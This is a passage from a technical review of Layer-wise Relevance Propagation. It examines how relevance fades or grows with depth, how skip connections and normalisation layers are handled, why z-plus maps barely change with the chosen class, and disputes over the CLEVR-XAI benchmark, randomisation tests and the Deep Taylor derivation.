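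Relevance can also be small because the network makes little use of an input. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) process sequences one step at a time and keep information in a memory cell. At each step, the network multiplies the stored value by a forget gate between 0 and 1, then adds new information. For a simplified LSTM, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* shows that the relevance of an earlier input contains the product of all the forget gates since then. If the gate is 0.9 at each step, an input from 50 steps ago keeps about 0.5 percent of its weight.

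The more recent inputs receive the rest of the relevance, so none is missing in this case. The backward pass reflects a real loss of information in the forward pass, so a rule that restored the early input's relevance would misrepresent the network. The remedy proposed in the paper therefore changes the network itself, fixing the forget gate at 1 so that the cell forgets nothing.

Allouche and Keshet describe a similar imbalance between types of input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, the text tokens received 90 percent of the relevance and the image tokens 10 percent, so relevance could seem to have vanished to a user who looked only at the image. In Qwen2-Audio-7B, the sound tokens received 34 percent. These figures are shares of the relevance that reached the tokens, so they do not show whether any was lost on the way.

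### Relevance that grows with depth

In LRP-alpha-beta with beta above 0, relevance can grow in absolute value instead of vanishing. With alpha 2 and beta 1, one unit of relevance becomes 2 units and −1 unit, so the total is still 1 but the sum of absolute values is 3. If the next layer does the same, the sum of absolute values can reach 9.

Binder and colleagues prove a limit on this growth for a starting relevance of 1. At t layers below the output, the positive relevances add up to at most

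2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t

With beta at 1, the limit on the positive relevances is 2 after one layer and 524,288 after ten. The negative relevances have a similar limit, and the total relevance stays at 1 throughout. With beta at 0, as in the z-plus rule, these limits do not grow with depth.

When beta is 1, the sum of absolute values can at most triple at each layer, so ten layers can produce no more than 29,525 units of positive relevance and 29,524 of negative relevance. Relevance can reach this limit only if every neuron receives shares of only one sign from the layer above. In practice, positive and negative shares meet at the same neurons and partly cancel, which slows the growth. The proof doesn't establish how much they cancel, so this has to be measured.

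After normalisation, a map with this fault would show strong red and blue areas rather than look faint. The difference between the red and blue totals would equal the score, which is tiny by comparison, so a small error in either total could be larger than the score.

Relevance can also grow when a rule divides by a sum whose terms nearly cancel. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* tested a rule that divides relevance between a gate and a signal in proportion to their pre-activations, which can have opposite signs. An epsilon of 0.001 was enough for the other rules, but this one needed 0.2, the smallest tested value that kept the numbers stable. Even then, its relevance maps were almost no better than random at identifying the words that mattered to the classifier.

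### Skip connections

When relevance reaches the addition at the end of a skip connection, a rule must divide it between the skip connection and the layers it bypasses. LRP-0 can treat the addition like any other weighted sum and divide the relevance in proportion to the value each contributes, which conserves the total.

However, the values can nearly cancel. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) give an example in which one branch has the value e^a and the other 1 − e^a, where a is a large number. The sum is always 1, so with a = 5, one unit of relevance becomes 148.4 on one branch and −147.4 on the other.

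The remedy rescales the relevance of the branches so that each branch's total lies between zero and the amount that arrived. In this example, both branches get about 0.5. The values no longer explode, but the second branch, which counted against the result, now has positive relevance.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, proposed a simpler rule for residual networks. For each neuron, it divides the relevance R according to the absolute values of what the skip (h_s) and the block (h_m) deliver:

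R_s = R · |h_s| / (|h_s| + |h_m|) and R_m = R · |h_m| / (|h_s| + |h_m|)

If the skip connection contributes 3 and the block contributes −2.99, their sum is only 0.01, so LRP-0 assigns them 300 and −299 times the relevance. This rule assigns each about half, but it also counts an opposing branch as a supporting one.

Otsuki and colleagues tested the rule on ResNet50, combined with z-plus in the other layers. They revealed each image's pixels in order of relevance, then removed them in the same order, and recorded the probability of the correct class. The score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. The results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in percent, were:

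| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original LRP | 1.1 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer | 37.1 |
| New method, no relevance to skips that copy their input | 51.0 |
| New method, equal split between skip and block | 51.7 |
| New method, split by absolute values | 54.5 |

On photographs of birds, the new method scored 58.2, original LRP 1.1 and the best competitor 45.7.

Much of the lead over Grad-CAM comes from rounding, which is unrelated to skip connections. Otsuki and colleagues round the finished maps to eight levels to reduce the concentration of relevance in irrelevant areas. In a version that sent no relevance through the skip connections that copy their input, rounding raised the score from 37.6, about level with Grad-CAM, to 51.0. The test depends only on the order of the pixels, and rounding can make two pixels tie but can't reverse their order. The improvement must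 therefore come from how the program ordered tied pixels.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) has since proposed splitting relevance by absolute values for additions in general, not just those in ResNets. The method is part of software that applies LRP to individual mathematical operations instead of whole layers. The software covered all but 25 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks, including image classifiers, language models and speech recognisers.

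Skip connections also make the share of relevance lost to epsilon differ between paths. ResNet50 has 16 blocks with three convolutional layers each. If ε / |z| is 0.1 in every convolutional layer and every skip copies its input unchanged, a path through all the blocks keeps about 1 percent as much of its relevance as a path that follows the skips. A large epsilon would therefore give the shortest paths a larger share of the remaining relevance, regardless of what the blocks contribute.

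### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each neuron's value, divides the result by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the mean and standard deviation stay fixed. The layer is then a multiplication and an addition, so one can merge it into the neighbouring weighted sum without changing the network's output. Binder and colleagues assume in their proofs that this has been done.

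The merged layer can have a large bias. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute a total of 5.0, and batch normalisation subtracts a mean of 4.9 without rescaling. The merged neuron has a bias of −4.9 and a pre-activation of 0.1, so by the formula of Bach and colleagues it passes 50 times its relevance to its inputs. The bias receives −49 times the relevance, so the total is conserved only if the bias's share is included.

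Otsuki and colleagues avoid this by passing relevance through batch normalisation unchanged. This conserves the total, but the resulting map doesn't reflect the effect of the subtraction. The two treatments can produce very different totals at the inputs for the same trained network, even with epsilon at zero.

Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes its mean and variance afresh from the values it receives. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that Gradient×Input loses nearly everything there:

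Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])) · Σ_j R(y_j)

Here x and y are the values entering and leaving the layer, and ε is a small constant inside the layer, separate from the one in LRP-epsilon. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, only 0.001 percent of the relevance remains. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse".

This happens because multiplying all the inputs by the same factor hardly changes the layer's output. The sum of Gradient×Input measures the response to this scaling, so it is close to zero even when individual inputs strongly affect the output.

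To prevent the collapse, Ali and colleagues treat the factor that rescales the values as a constant during the backward pass. The rest of the layer is linear, so the LRP-0 rule can divide the relevance and conserve it. The collapse, which affects a gradient method, is the clearest case of vanishing relevance in the literature.

### Does LRP fade in large models?

The table of compounded losses suggests that relevance under LRP-epsilon should fade as networks become deeper. Allouche and Keshet claim nearly the opposite, that gradient-based attributions may shrink or explode in magnitude across layers, whereas LRP preserves relevance.

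They state this as a property of the method and do not measure it. Their rules include an epsilon, which absorbs some relevance. They also leave out the relevance of the biases and say that conservation still holds, which is true only if the denominator leaves out the bias too. One of their formulas does leave it out, but the general formula they derive it from does not. The biases may matter little in practice, since many language models have few or none.

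The contrast between LRP and gradients does not hold for every network. In a ReLU network without biases, Gradient×Input gives the same relevances as LRP-0, so at any depth its total vanishes only if the score does. The contrast is fairer in transformers, where Gradient×Input loses the total at layer normalisation and adapted LRP rules preserve it.

Results from large models show that LRP remains useful there. When Allouche and Keshet used relevance to steer LLaVA-1.5-7B, its accuracy on questions about whether an object appears in a photograph rose from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. Lee and Millan Arias applied LRP-gamma, with a gamma of 0.001, to language models of 335 and 780 million parameters. They found that the highest-ranked word or word part fell within the model's own answer for more than 97 percent of questions. Uniform losses of relevance don't change the ranking, so this result rules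 out serious distortion in those models but not a fall in total relevance.

Few studies have measured total relevance directly. Otsuki and colleagues summed the relevances in ResNet50 at the input of the last block, the input of the first block and the image itself, for 100 ImageNet photographs. All three sums matched the class probability from which the backward pass started. But every rule they used conserves relevance by construction, so the match mainly confirms that the code is correct. It shows that depth alone does not make relevance vanish, but it provides no evidence about LRP-epsilon.

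Conserving total relevance is also weak evidence that the relevance map is right. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out that LRP rules can conserve relevance at every layer and still give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

No published study appears to have tracked total relevance under LRP-epsilon layer by layer, or compared it across models of increasing size. The claim that relevance fades in large models is therefore based on the algebra and on scattered reports of numerical problems. Most of those reports describe relevance growing rather than fading. The innsight developers warn that relevance can become too large for the computer's arithmetic, and Nyiri and Gibaru encountered overflow on ResNet50.

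The missing experiment would need few resources. Researchers could train networks of different depths on the same task, run LRP with several values of epsilon, and record both sums at every layer, listing the biases' shares separately. They would also need to compare each normalised map with the one produced using a negligible epsilon, to see whether the losses were uneven enough to matter.

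## Are positive rules robust, or do they ignore the later layers?

Under the z-plus rule, total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, apart from relevance assigned to the biases. But the relevance in a map can sum to the full score while the map looks nearly the same for every class. Supporters of positive rules call their maps robust and critics call them insensitive, and both descriptions follow from the same algebra.

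The z-plus rule is robust against small denominators because its positive terms cannot cancel. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) implements the rule without a numerical stabiliser by propagating no relevance back from a neuron that has no positive contributions.

A rule can also be robust to small changes in the input. In the measurements from earlier sections, z-plus mostly did better on this. On VGG-16, for example, z-plus maps changed less than half as much as LRP-epsilon maps when the image changed slightly.

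Relevance maps should be robust to some changes in the network's weights but not to others. If someone rescales the weights without changing the network's function, the maps should stay the same. But if someone swaps the output weights of "cat" and "dog", the map for "cat" should become the old map for "dog", because the cat score is now what the dog score used to be. A rule that gives both classes the same map would leave the map for "cat" unchanged.

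### Bounds that hold for any weights

In September 2025, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan published the strongest theoretical case for robustness. Their argument uses the matrices of fractions from the first section, with one column for each upper neuron. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives the relevance map, much as multiplying matrices of derivatives gives the gradient.

Under the z-plus rule, every entry of these matrices lies between 0 and 1 and every column sums to 1, if the biases receive no share. If the backward pass starts with a total relevance of 1 at the output, each lower layer also has a total of 1, so no single relevance can be negative or exceed 1. This holds at any depth and for any weights.

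The corresponding bound for the gradient is a product of the norms of all the weight matrices. If 16 weight matrices each have a norm of 2, for example, the bound allows values to span a range of about 131,000. Binder and colleagues compare the effect of positive rules to gradient clipping, a training technique that caps the size of gradients.

Independence from the weights depends partly on the starting value. LRP normally starts from the score, which depends on the weights, and the relevances then lie between 0 and that score. The fractions remain bounded whatever the starting value.

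The bound matters when people average maps over many altered copies of an input. In medical imaging, for example, researchers often vary the colours of an image and average the results, so that the outcome depends less on incidental features of the picture. SmoothGrad, a method for reducing noise in gradient maps, averages over copies with random noise added. The more a method's values can vary, the more copies the average needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a sufficient number:

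m = (range)² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

With this many independent copies, the average for one input is within t of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ. For z-plus the range is 1, so 185 copies are enough for a tolerance of 0.1 with 95 percent probability.

This guarantee is too loose to be directly useful for images. VGG-16 has 150,528 input values, so if they share a total relevance of 1, the average relevance is about 0.000007, and a tolerance of 0.1 is about 15,000 times that. Guaranteeing a tolerance as small as the average relevance would require about 42 billion copies by the formula. The inequality depends only on the range of possible values, and real maps vary far less than it allows, so the practical case has to rest on measurements.

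### How fast averaged maps settle

Binder and colleagues repeatedly altered each of the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, using either Gaussian noise or random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. For each image they computed two averages from separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies and measured the distance between them, which is small when a method's averages converge quickly.

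They did this for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and for Swin-V2-Tiny, an image transformer. The table shows how many times larger the median distance was for a gradient method than for z-plus, with 25 copies in each average. For the last two columns, the researchers first rescaled the averaged maps to the same overall size.

| Network | Alteration | Squared gradient, not rescaled | Squared gradient, rescaled | Gradient×Input, rescaled |
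|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | Noise | 2,378 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | Colour | 5,372 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Noise | 447 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Colour | 1,247 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | Noise | 14,156 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | Colour | 52,691 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The ratios in the thousands arise mostly because gradient maps contain larger numbers. Normalising a map before looking at it removes that difference, so the rescaled columns are the ones that matter. In those columns z-plus still does better in every case, and with 100 copies its advantage over the squared gradient grows to between 3.0 and 5.1.

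These gains are useful because the distance between averages shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies. A ratio of 2.2 therefore means the gradient method needs about five times as many copies to do as well. The last column is also evidence about LRP-0, because LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input in ReLU networks such as ResNet-50. The experiment did not include LRP-epsilon.

The advantage seems to come from leaving out negative contributions. When Binder and colleagues used LRP-alpha-beta with beta set to 1, which includes negative contributions, the rescaled ratios against the squared gradient fell to between 0.9 and 1.5 with 25 copies. On ResNet-50, that rule was no better than the gradient.

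With gamma at 100 or 1,000, LRP-gamma is very close to z-plus, and on the convolutional networks it did about as well in most cases. On Swin-V2-Tiny, however, its rescaled averages settled more slowly than those of the squared gradient, with ratios of 0.3 to 0.4. The likely cause is that the rule's denominator can still approach zero when a neuron's negative contributions outweigh its positive ones by a factor of about gamma. A ReLU would switch such a neuron off, but a transformer's activation functions can let relevance through it. Binder and colleagues state a condition on gamma that excludes this case, but they did not check whether their settings met it.

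Fast convergence alone does not make an explanation good, because a method that returned the same picture for every input would converge after one copy. Binder and colleagues do not claim that their results show which method is best overall. They say the weight-free bounds explain why randomising a network's later layers changes LRP maps so little, the behaviour critics object to.

### Deliberate changes to the input

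Random noise is a mild test, because an attacker can look for the small change that disturbs a map most. The z-plus rule offers limited protection against this, since it limits how large a relevance can be but not how quickly it can change. Suppose a neuron has two inputs of 0.01, each with a weight of 100. Its output is 2, and each input receives a relevance of 1. If the inputs change to 0.02 and 0, the output is still 2, but the first input now has all the relevance. If the inputs are pixels between 0 and 1, a change of less than three brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel has moved half the relevance.

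Published tests give little evidence about z-plus. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examines several LRP rules, including alpha 1 with beta 0, on inputs altered to fool the network. In one example, the attack changed the relevance maps but not the prediction. The maps' robustness score was 0.46 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for a Bayesian one, which uses a distribution over weights instead of a single set. That example used LRP-epsilon, so it shows an effect of the network, not of positive rules.

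*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) added Gaussian noise to images and found that the similarity between the original and new attribution maps fell faster than the network's accuracy. The methods tested include LRP, gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU. The finding is a reason for caution about attribution maps in general, but it does not settle whether z-plus resists an attack better than a rule with a sizeable epsilon.

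### Why the choice of class fades

The same matrices that keep relevance within bounds also reduce the influence of the starting point. Take a network with two neurons in every layer, and suppose that each backward step uses the matrix with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). Relevance that starts at class 1 is (1, 0), and after one step it is (0.7, 0.3). Relevance that starts at class 2 is (0, 1), and after one step it is (0.4, 0.6). Further steps give:

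| Steps | Started at class 1 | Started at class 2 | Difference in the first neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

Each step multiplies the difference by 0.3. Both rows of relevance approach (4/7, 3/7), which the matrix leaves unchanged. Both totals remain exactly 1, so checking conservation would not reveal this convergence. If the two classes had scores of 10 and 5, one map would be twice as strong as the other, but normalising the maps for display would remove that difference too.

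The difference between two classes' relevance vectors shrinks because each neuron collects relevance from several neurons in the layer above. If some of those neurons have more relevance for the first class and others have more for the second, the differences partly cancel when they are added. When the fractions of relevance that each neuron passes down are non-negative and sum to one, the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors can never grow from one layer to the layer below.

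This damping reduces differences caused by noise in the upper layers, which is a benefit, but it equally reduces differences caused by the choice of class, which is a fault.

Negative fractions can keep the results from different starting points from converging. In the small network from the first section, all the relevance can start at one hidden neuron or at the other. The step down to the inputs multiplies the difference between these two cases by 0.5 under z-plus and by 1.5 under LRP-0, so LRP-0 makes them easier to tell apart. LRP-gamma lies in between, with a factor of 1.17 for a gamma of 0.25 and 0.83 for a gamma of 1.

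Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the product of a long sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. Any relevance passed down through such a matrix produces the same pattern, which can vary only in strength and sign.

In their geometric argument, the columns of the first matrix are arrows that enclose a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix mixes these arrows with non-negative weights, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. Under the theorem's conditions, the cone keeps narrowing until it is effectively one line. In their simulations with different kinds of non-negative matrix, it narrowed exponentially fast.

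The theorem assumes that the matrices settle to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal if the upper neurons they describe share no lower neurons. Some layers of real networks have such columns. A 1×1 convolution, for example, mixes the channels at each position of an image but never mixes positions, so convergence happens separately at each position. Larger kernels overlap and mix neighbouring positions, so convergence spreads across positions, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

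Skip connections also slow this convergence. If half of the relevance in the example bypasses each matrix unchanged, the difference is multiplied by 0.65 at each step instead of 0.3. After 16 steps, the number of blocks in ResNet-50, it is still only 0.001. How far real networks converge over their finite number of layers has to be measured experimentally.

### Evidence from trained networks

In 2018, before anyone had explained this insensitivity, Gu, Yang and Tresp observed it in three standard ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*). They used the bounded rule in the first layer and z-plus in all the others. For each image, they made one map for each of the three most likely classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical, and all showed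 the same foreground objects.

Gu and colleagues attribute the problem to the forward pass. The image alone determines which neurons are active and which neuron has the largest activation in each max-pooling region. Relevance can reach only those neurons, so in their view the pattern of the map is fixed before anyone chooses a class.

That account is incomplete, because Gradient×Input follows the same active neurons and pooling winners, yet its maps change with the class. Sixt and colleagues also reject it, and their theorem gives a better explanation. The active neurons determine where relevance can go, but the non-negative fractions distribute it in nearly the same proportions for every class.

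Sixt and colleagues tested their account on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. The small network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. They used 200 validation images and several tests.

One test used structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical pictures, to compare the maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class on the same image. The similarity was very close to 1 for z-plus and the other rules that the theory predicts will converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 were nearly indistinguishable.

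Sixt and colleagues also replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downward. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed this sanity check in 2018, arguing that an explanation of a trained network should change when the training is undone. The z-plus maps kept a similarity close to 1 with the original maps even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. The sign of the whole map sometimes flipped, so Sixt and colleagues also compared inverted maps and reported the higher of the two similarities.

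In the most direct test, the researchers kept the network unchanged and assigned two random relevance vectors to an upper layer. They propagated both downward and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Almost every rule that modifies the gradient reached at least 0.99, and the median for z-plus in the six-layer network exceeded 0.999999. The vectors did not converge under LRP-0 or DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those of a reference input.

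DeepLIFT's rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is strong evidence that separating positive and negative relevance causes the convergence.

A few negative fractions do not prevent convergence. LRP-alpha-beta still converged with alpha 2 and beta 1. With alpha 5 and beta 4, it converged on ResNet-50 but less strongly on VGG-16. Large enough values of alpha and beta prevent convergence but produce noisy maps.

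In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine similarities separately for each position in the image. A value of 0.99 therefore means that relevance divides among the channels at a given position in nearly the same way, whatever relevance arrives from the layers above. It does not measure how much relevance each position receives. Comparing whole maps for different classes settles that question for uniform z-plus, but the distinction matters for composites.

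### How much composites restore

Sixt and colleagues also tested two composites that use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-alpha-beta in the convolutional layers, one with alpha set to 1 and the other with alpha set to 2.

The composites helped on VGG-16. Their maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and the relevance did not converge in the fully connected layers, though it began to converge once it entered the convolutional layers. The upper layers could still change the strength of the relevance in each region of the image, but not which details the map highlighted within a region.

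The improvement did not occur in ResNet-50. That network has only one fully connected layer, preceded by a step that averages over all positions of the last convolutional layer, so every position receives the same gradient in the backward pass. The last convolutional layers use a grid of only 7×7 positions, so a few 3×3 kernels are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

This result fits the localisation scores in the section on mixing rules, where composites gained most on photographs with several classes. A score based on a box around the object measures the coarse information that a composite preserves, not whether the highlighted whiskers or ears are evidence for this class in particular.

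Sixt and colleagues also did not test composites that use LRP-gamma with a small gamma in the convolutional layers, a setting that keeps many of the negative contributions. The factors from the small network suggest that such a composite would converge more slowly than one with z-plus, but with more noise. The name "composite" therefore does not guarantee that a rule is sensitive to the class, which matters to anyone who needs to compare classes.

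Gu and colleagues proposed a different remedy, contrastive LRP. For the class "zebra", it makes one map in the usual way and a second map that starts with the same total relevance spread evenly over all the other classes. It subtracts the second map from the first and keeps only the positive values. Another version builds the second map by reversing the signs of the weights into the "zebra" output.

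In the two-neuron example, the maps for the two classes after five steps are (0.5725, 0.4275) and (0.5700, 0.4300). Subtracting the second map from the first removes what they share and leaves (0.0024, −0.0024). Normalisation then stretches this small class difference over the full colour scale, which makes it visible.

Sixt and colleagues correctly object that subtracting maps does not stop the convergence. The difference between the maps has passed through the same matrices as the maps themselves. In a long chain of matrices it becomes very small, and with many neurons per layer its shape also tends to depend little on the class. Contrastive maps can point to the right object in networks of ordinary depth, but their fine detail is less reliable than their sharpness suggests.

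### The CLEVR-XAI dispute

The best result for the z-plus rule seems to contradict all this. It comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek. Their benchmark asks questions about scenes of three to ten simple objects, and a typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"

The network was a relation network, which compares pairs of positions in the image in the light of the question. It answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues then measured what fraction of each map's relevance fell on the object in question, and how many of the highest-ranked pixels did:

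| Method | Relevance on the object | Top-ranked pixels on the object |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus, bounded rule in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

LRP-epsilon with an epsilon of 0.001 in every layer did very poorly. A composite with LRP-epsilon in the last three layers did no better than z-plus in every layer, and sometimes slightly worse, whereas composites usually do better on image classifiers. The researchers used the benchmark itself to choose the best version of each method, but the gaps are too large to be explained by that choice.

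Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence described by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf might matter only in networks with very many layers, since it did not seem to harm the maps of their 12-layer network. The measurements on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network are evidence against this.

They also argued that an image classifier detects all the important features of an image, whatever class someone later asks about, and that only the last layer combines these features into separate class scores. Similar maps for different classes might therefore represent the network accurately. This argument has some merit, because most of the processing is shared. But the last layer gives the same features different weights for different classes, and some features count for one class and against another. A map meant to explain one class score should show that difference.

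In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment. They trained their own relation network, which reached 93.47 percent accuracy, close to the original's 93.3 percent. For 1,000 cases, they compared the z-plus map for the correct answer with the map for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with the map for the correct answer to a different question about the same scene.

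Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but changing the answer produced no visible difference. The overall distributions of pixel differences were similar in both comparisons, though changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels with the largest possible difference.

The relation network's design explains how both findings can be true. The network attaches a summary of the question to every pair of image positions, well before the final layers. The question therefore affects which neurons respond during the forward pass, and neurons respond more strongly at positions that match it. The z-plus rule divides relevance according to these responses, so its maps follow the question even if the last layers have no effect on them.

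The benchmark only tested explanations of the answer the network gave, so it could not have revealed the problem. Its high scores are good evidence that z-plus locates the information the network used, but no evidence that it shows why the network answered "sphere" rather than "cube".

One weakness of the replication is that the evidence for a sphere and the evidence for a cube lie on the same object, so even a perfect map for the wrong answer might highlight the same place. The maps for the two answers should differ in sign or in which parts of the outline they highlight, not in which object they highlight. The cat and dog photograph is a harder test because the evidence for the two classes lies in different parts of the picture.

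Sixt and Landgraf argue that if someone retrains only the final layers for a new task, or alters them so that the network labels cubes as spheres, the z-plus map will hardly change. The map would then be useless for checking whether the alteration had worked.

### Are randomisation tests fair?

Several developers of LRP have questioned the tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) begin by noting that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP score badly on tests that randomise the network from the top down. But these methods clearly beat the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients at finding the regions that matter to a prediction.

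That second test used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. The researchers replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred patches, one after another, and recorded how the class score fell. Blurring roughly preserves the image's colours, so the altered images look less artificial than they would with random pixels.

Part of their explanation concerns noise. Maps score better on the randomisation test when they change more, and structural similarity, which is used to measure that change, depends on how strongly two maps vary together. Binder, Weber and colleagues prove that, among pairs of maps that do not tend to vary in opposite directions, expected similarity is lowest when the maps are unrelated. A method that produced new random numbers each time would therefore score very well. Gradient maps in deep networks contain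 a lot of noise, which improves their scores without making them better explanations.

They also argue that randomising the upper layers changes the network less than it seems to. When they randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores, because much of the signal went through the skip connection. The LRP map barely changed, which was the right result because the network's output had barely changed either. The part of the map that came through the randomised layer did change considerably.

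Even without skip connections, part of a relevance map should survive when the later layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier built on top of them can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron takes randomly weighted input from two equal-sized groups of neurons below it, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By the theorem in the paper, if the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3 percent chance of contributing more.

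These arguments rule out using the test to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder, Weber and colleagues still agree that changing the weights should change the network and therefore the explanation, and that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all.

Even with that concession, most of the case against uniform z-plus still holds. Noise can explain why gradient maps score well, but not why z-plus maps for different classes are almost identical. Comparing classes does not randomise any weights, so arguments about damaged networks do not apply to it. The cosine test uses neither random weights nor structural similarity.

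The blurring experiment does not answer the objection to the rule either, because it tracks the score of one class in images that mostly show one main object. A map that marks the main object regardless of the selected class will do well on it. Such a map is enough for some applications. Sixt and colleagues mention networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are informative and the data contain little conflicting evidence.

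Researchers could test the disputed property on an image with two objects by covering each one in turn and recording both class scores. If covering the cat lowers the "cat" score and raises the "dog" score, the maps for the two classes should differ accordingly. The mosaic test in the section on mixing rules came close to this, and both z-plus and LRP-epsilon scored near zero on it, far below contrastive LRP. So z-plus fails even without randomisation. But LRP-epsilon does almost as badly, so keeping the negative contributions is not enough to produce a map that highlights the right object.

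## Does Taylor's theorem justify the Deep Taylor rules?

The class insensitivity of z-plus is awkward for Deep Taylor Decomposition, whose developers meant it to separate good rules from bad ones. Others later cited the theory as a reason to trust the maps. A 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues, for example, listed "theoretical underpinning" among LRP's main advantages.

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf examined the derivation and concluded that DTD violates its own assumptions and can justify almost any explanation.

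### The linear-region condition

In a ReLU network, a first-order Taylor expansion is guaranteed to give the right score at the input only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf define this region as all points connected to the input by a path along which the gradient stays constant.

In the small network from the first section, the score near the input (2, 1) is 4x_1 − x_2. The point (3, 1) lies in the same region and has a score of 11, so expanding there gives 11 − 4 = 7, the correct score for the input. The point (1, 2) lies in another region, where the first hidden neuron is off. The score there is 5 and the gradient is (1, 2), so the expansion gives 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 instead of 7. This error has no limit in general, since the gradient in another region can be very different.

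The usual criteria for choosing a root point do not require it to lie in the same linear region as the actual values. Kobayashi and colleagues ask for a point close to these values where the neuron's relevance is zero. For pixels, the point must also stay within the allowed range. A point can meet all three requirements and still lie in a different region, particularly in a deep network, where the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

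According to the paper's first proposition, expanding one layer at a time does not relax the condition, since the admissible region for a layer's root points is no larger than the linear region of the part of the network above them. When a rule conserves relevance, this follows because the relevances in a layer add up to the score. If the gradient of every neuron's relevance stays the same between two points, the gradient of the score must stay the same too.

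This reasoning applies to a root point that is valid for all the neurons in a layer at once. DTD gives each neuron its own root point, which can weaken the requirement. For example, a network with one input and the score f = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) has a score of 3 at x = 2, where the linear region is everything above 1. The score in that region never falls below 1, so a single expansion of the whole network must leave at least 1 unexplained. DTD expands the first neuron at 0 and the second at 1, giving relevances of 2 and 1, which add up to the full score. Both expansions are exact, even though 0 lies outside the network's linear region.

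Sixt and Landgraf themselves accept every point on the active side of a neuron as a valid expansion point in a network with one hidden layer, so the Deep Taylor derivation is sound for such networks. Problems arise when DTD has to expand a relevance that itself came from an expansion.

### Fixed root points

Let x_i be the outputs of a layer, and write the relevance R_j of each neuron above it as a function of them. If all the upper neurons share a root point x̃, neuron i receives

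R_i = Σ_j ∂R_j/∂x_i · (x_i − x̃_i)

To go down another layer, DTD needs the derivatives of R_i. Inside a linear region the factors ∂R_j/∂x_i are constant, provided that the same was true in the layers above. If the root point is also constant, R_i depends only on x_i, and its derivative is Σ_j ∂R_j/∂x_i. This is the derivative of the total relevance above, so the total relevance has the same gradient before and after the step. At the top, the total relevance is the score f. Repeating the step down to the inputs therefore gives

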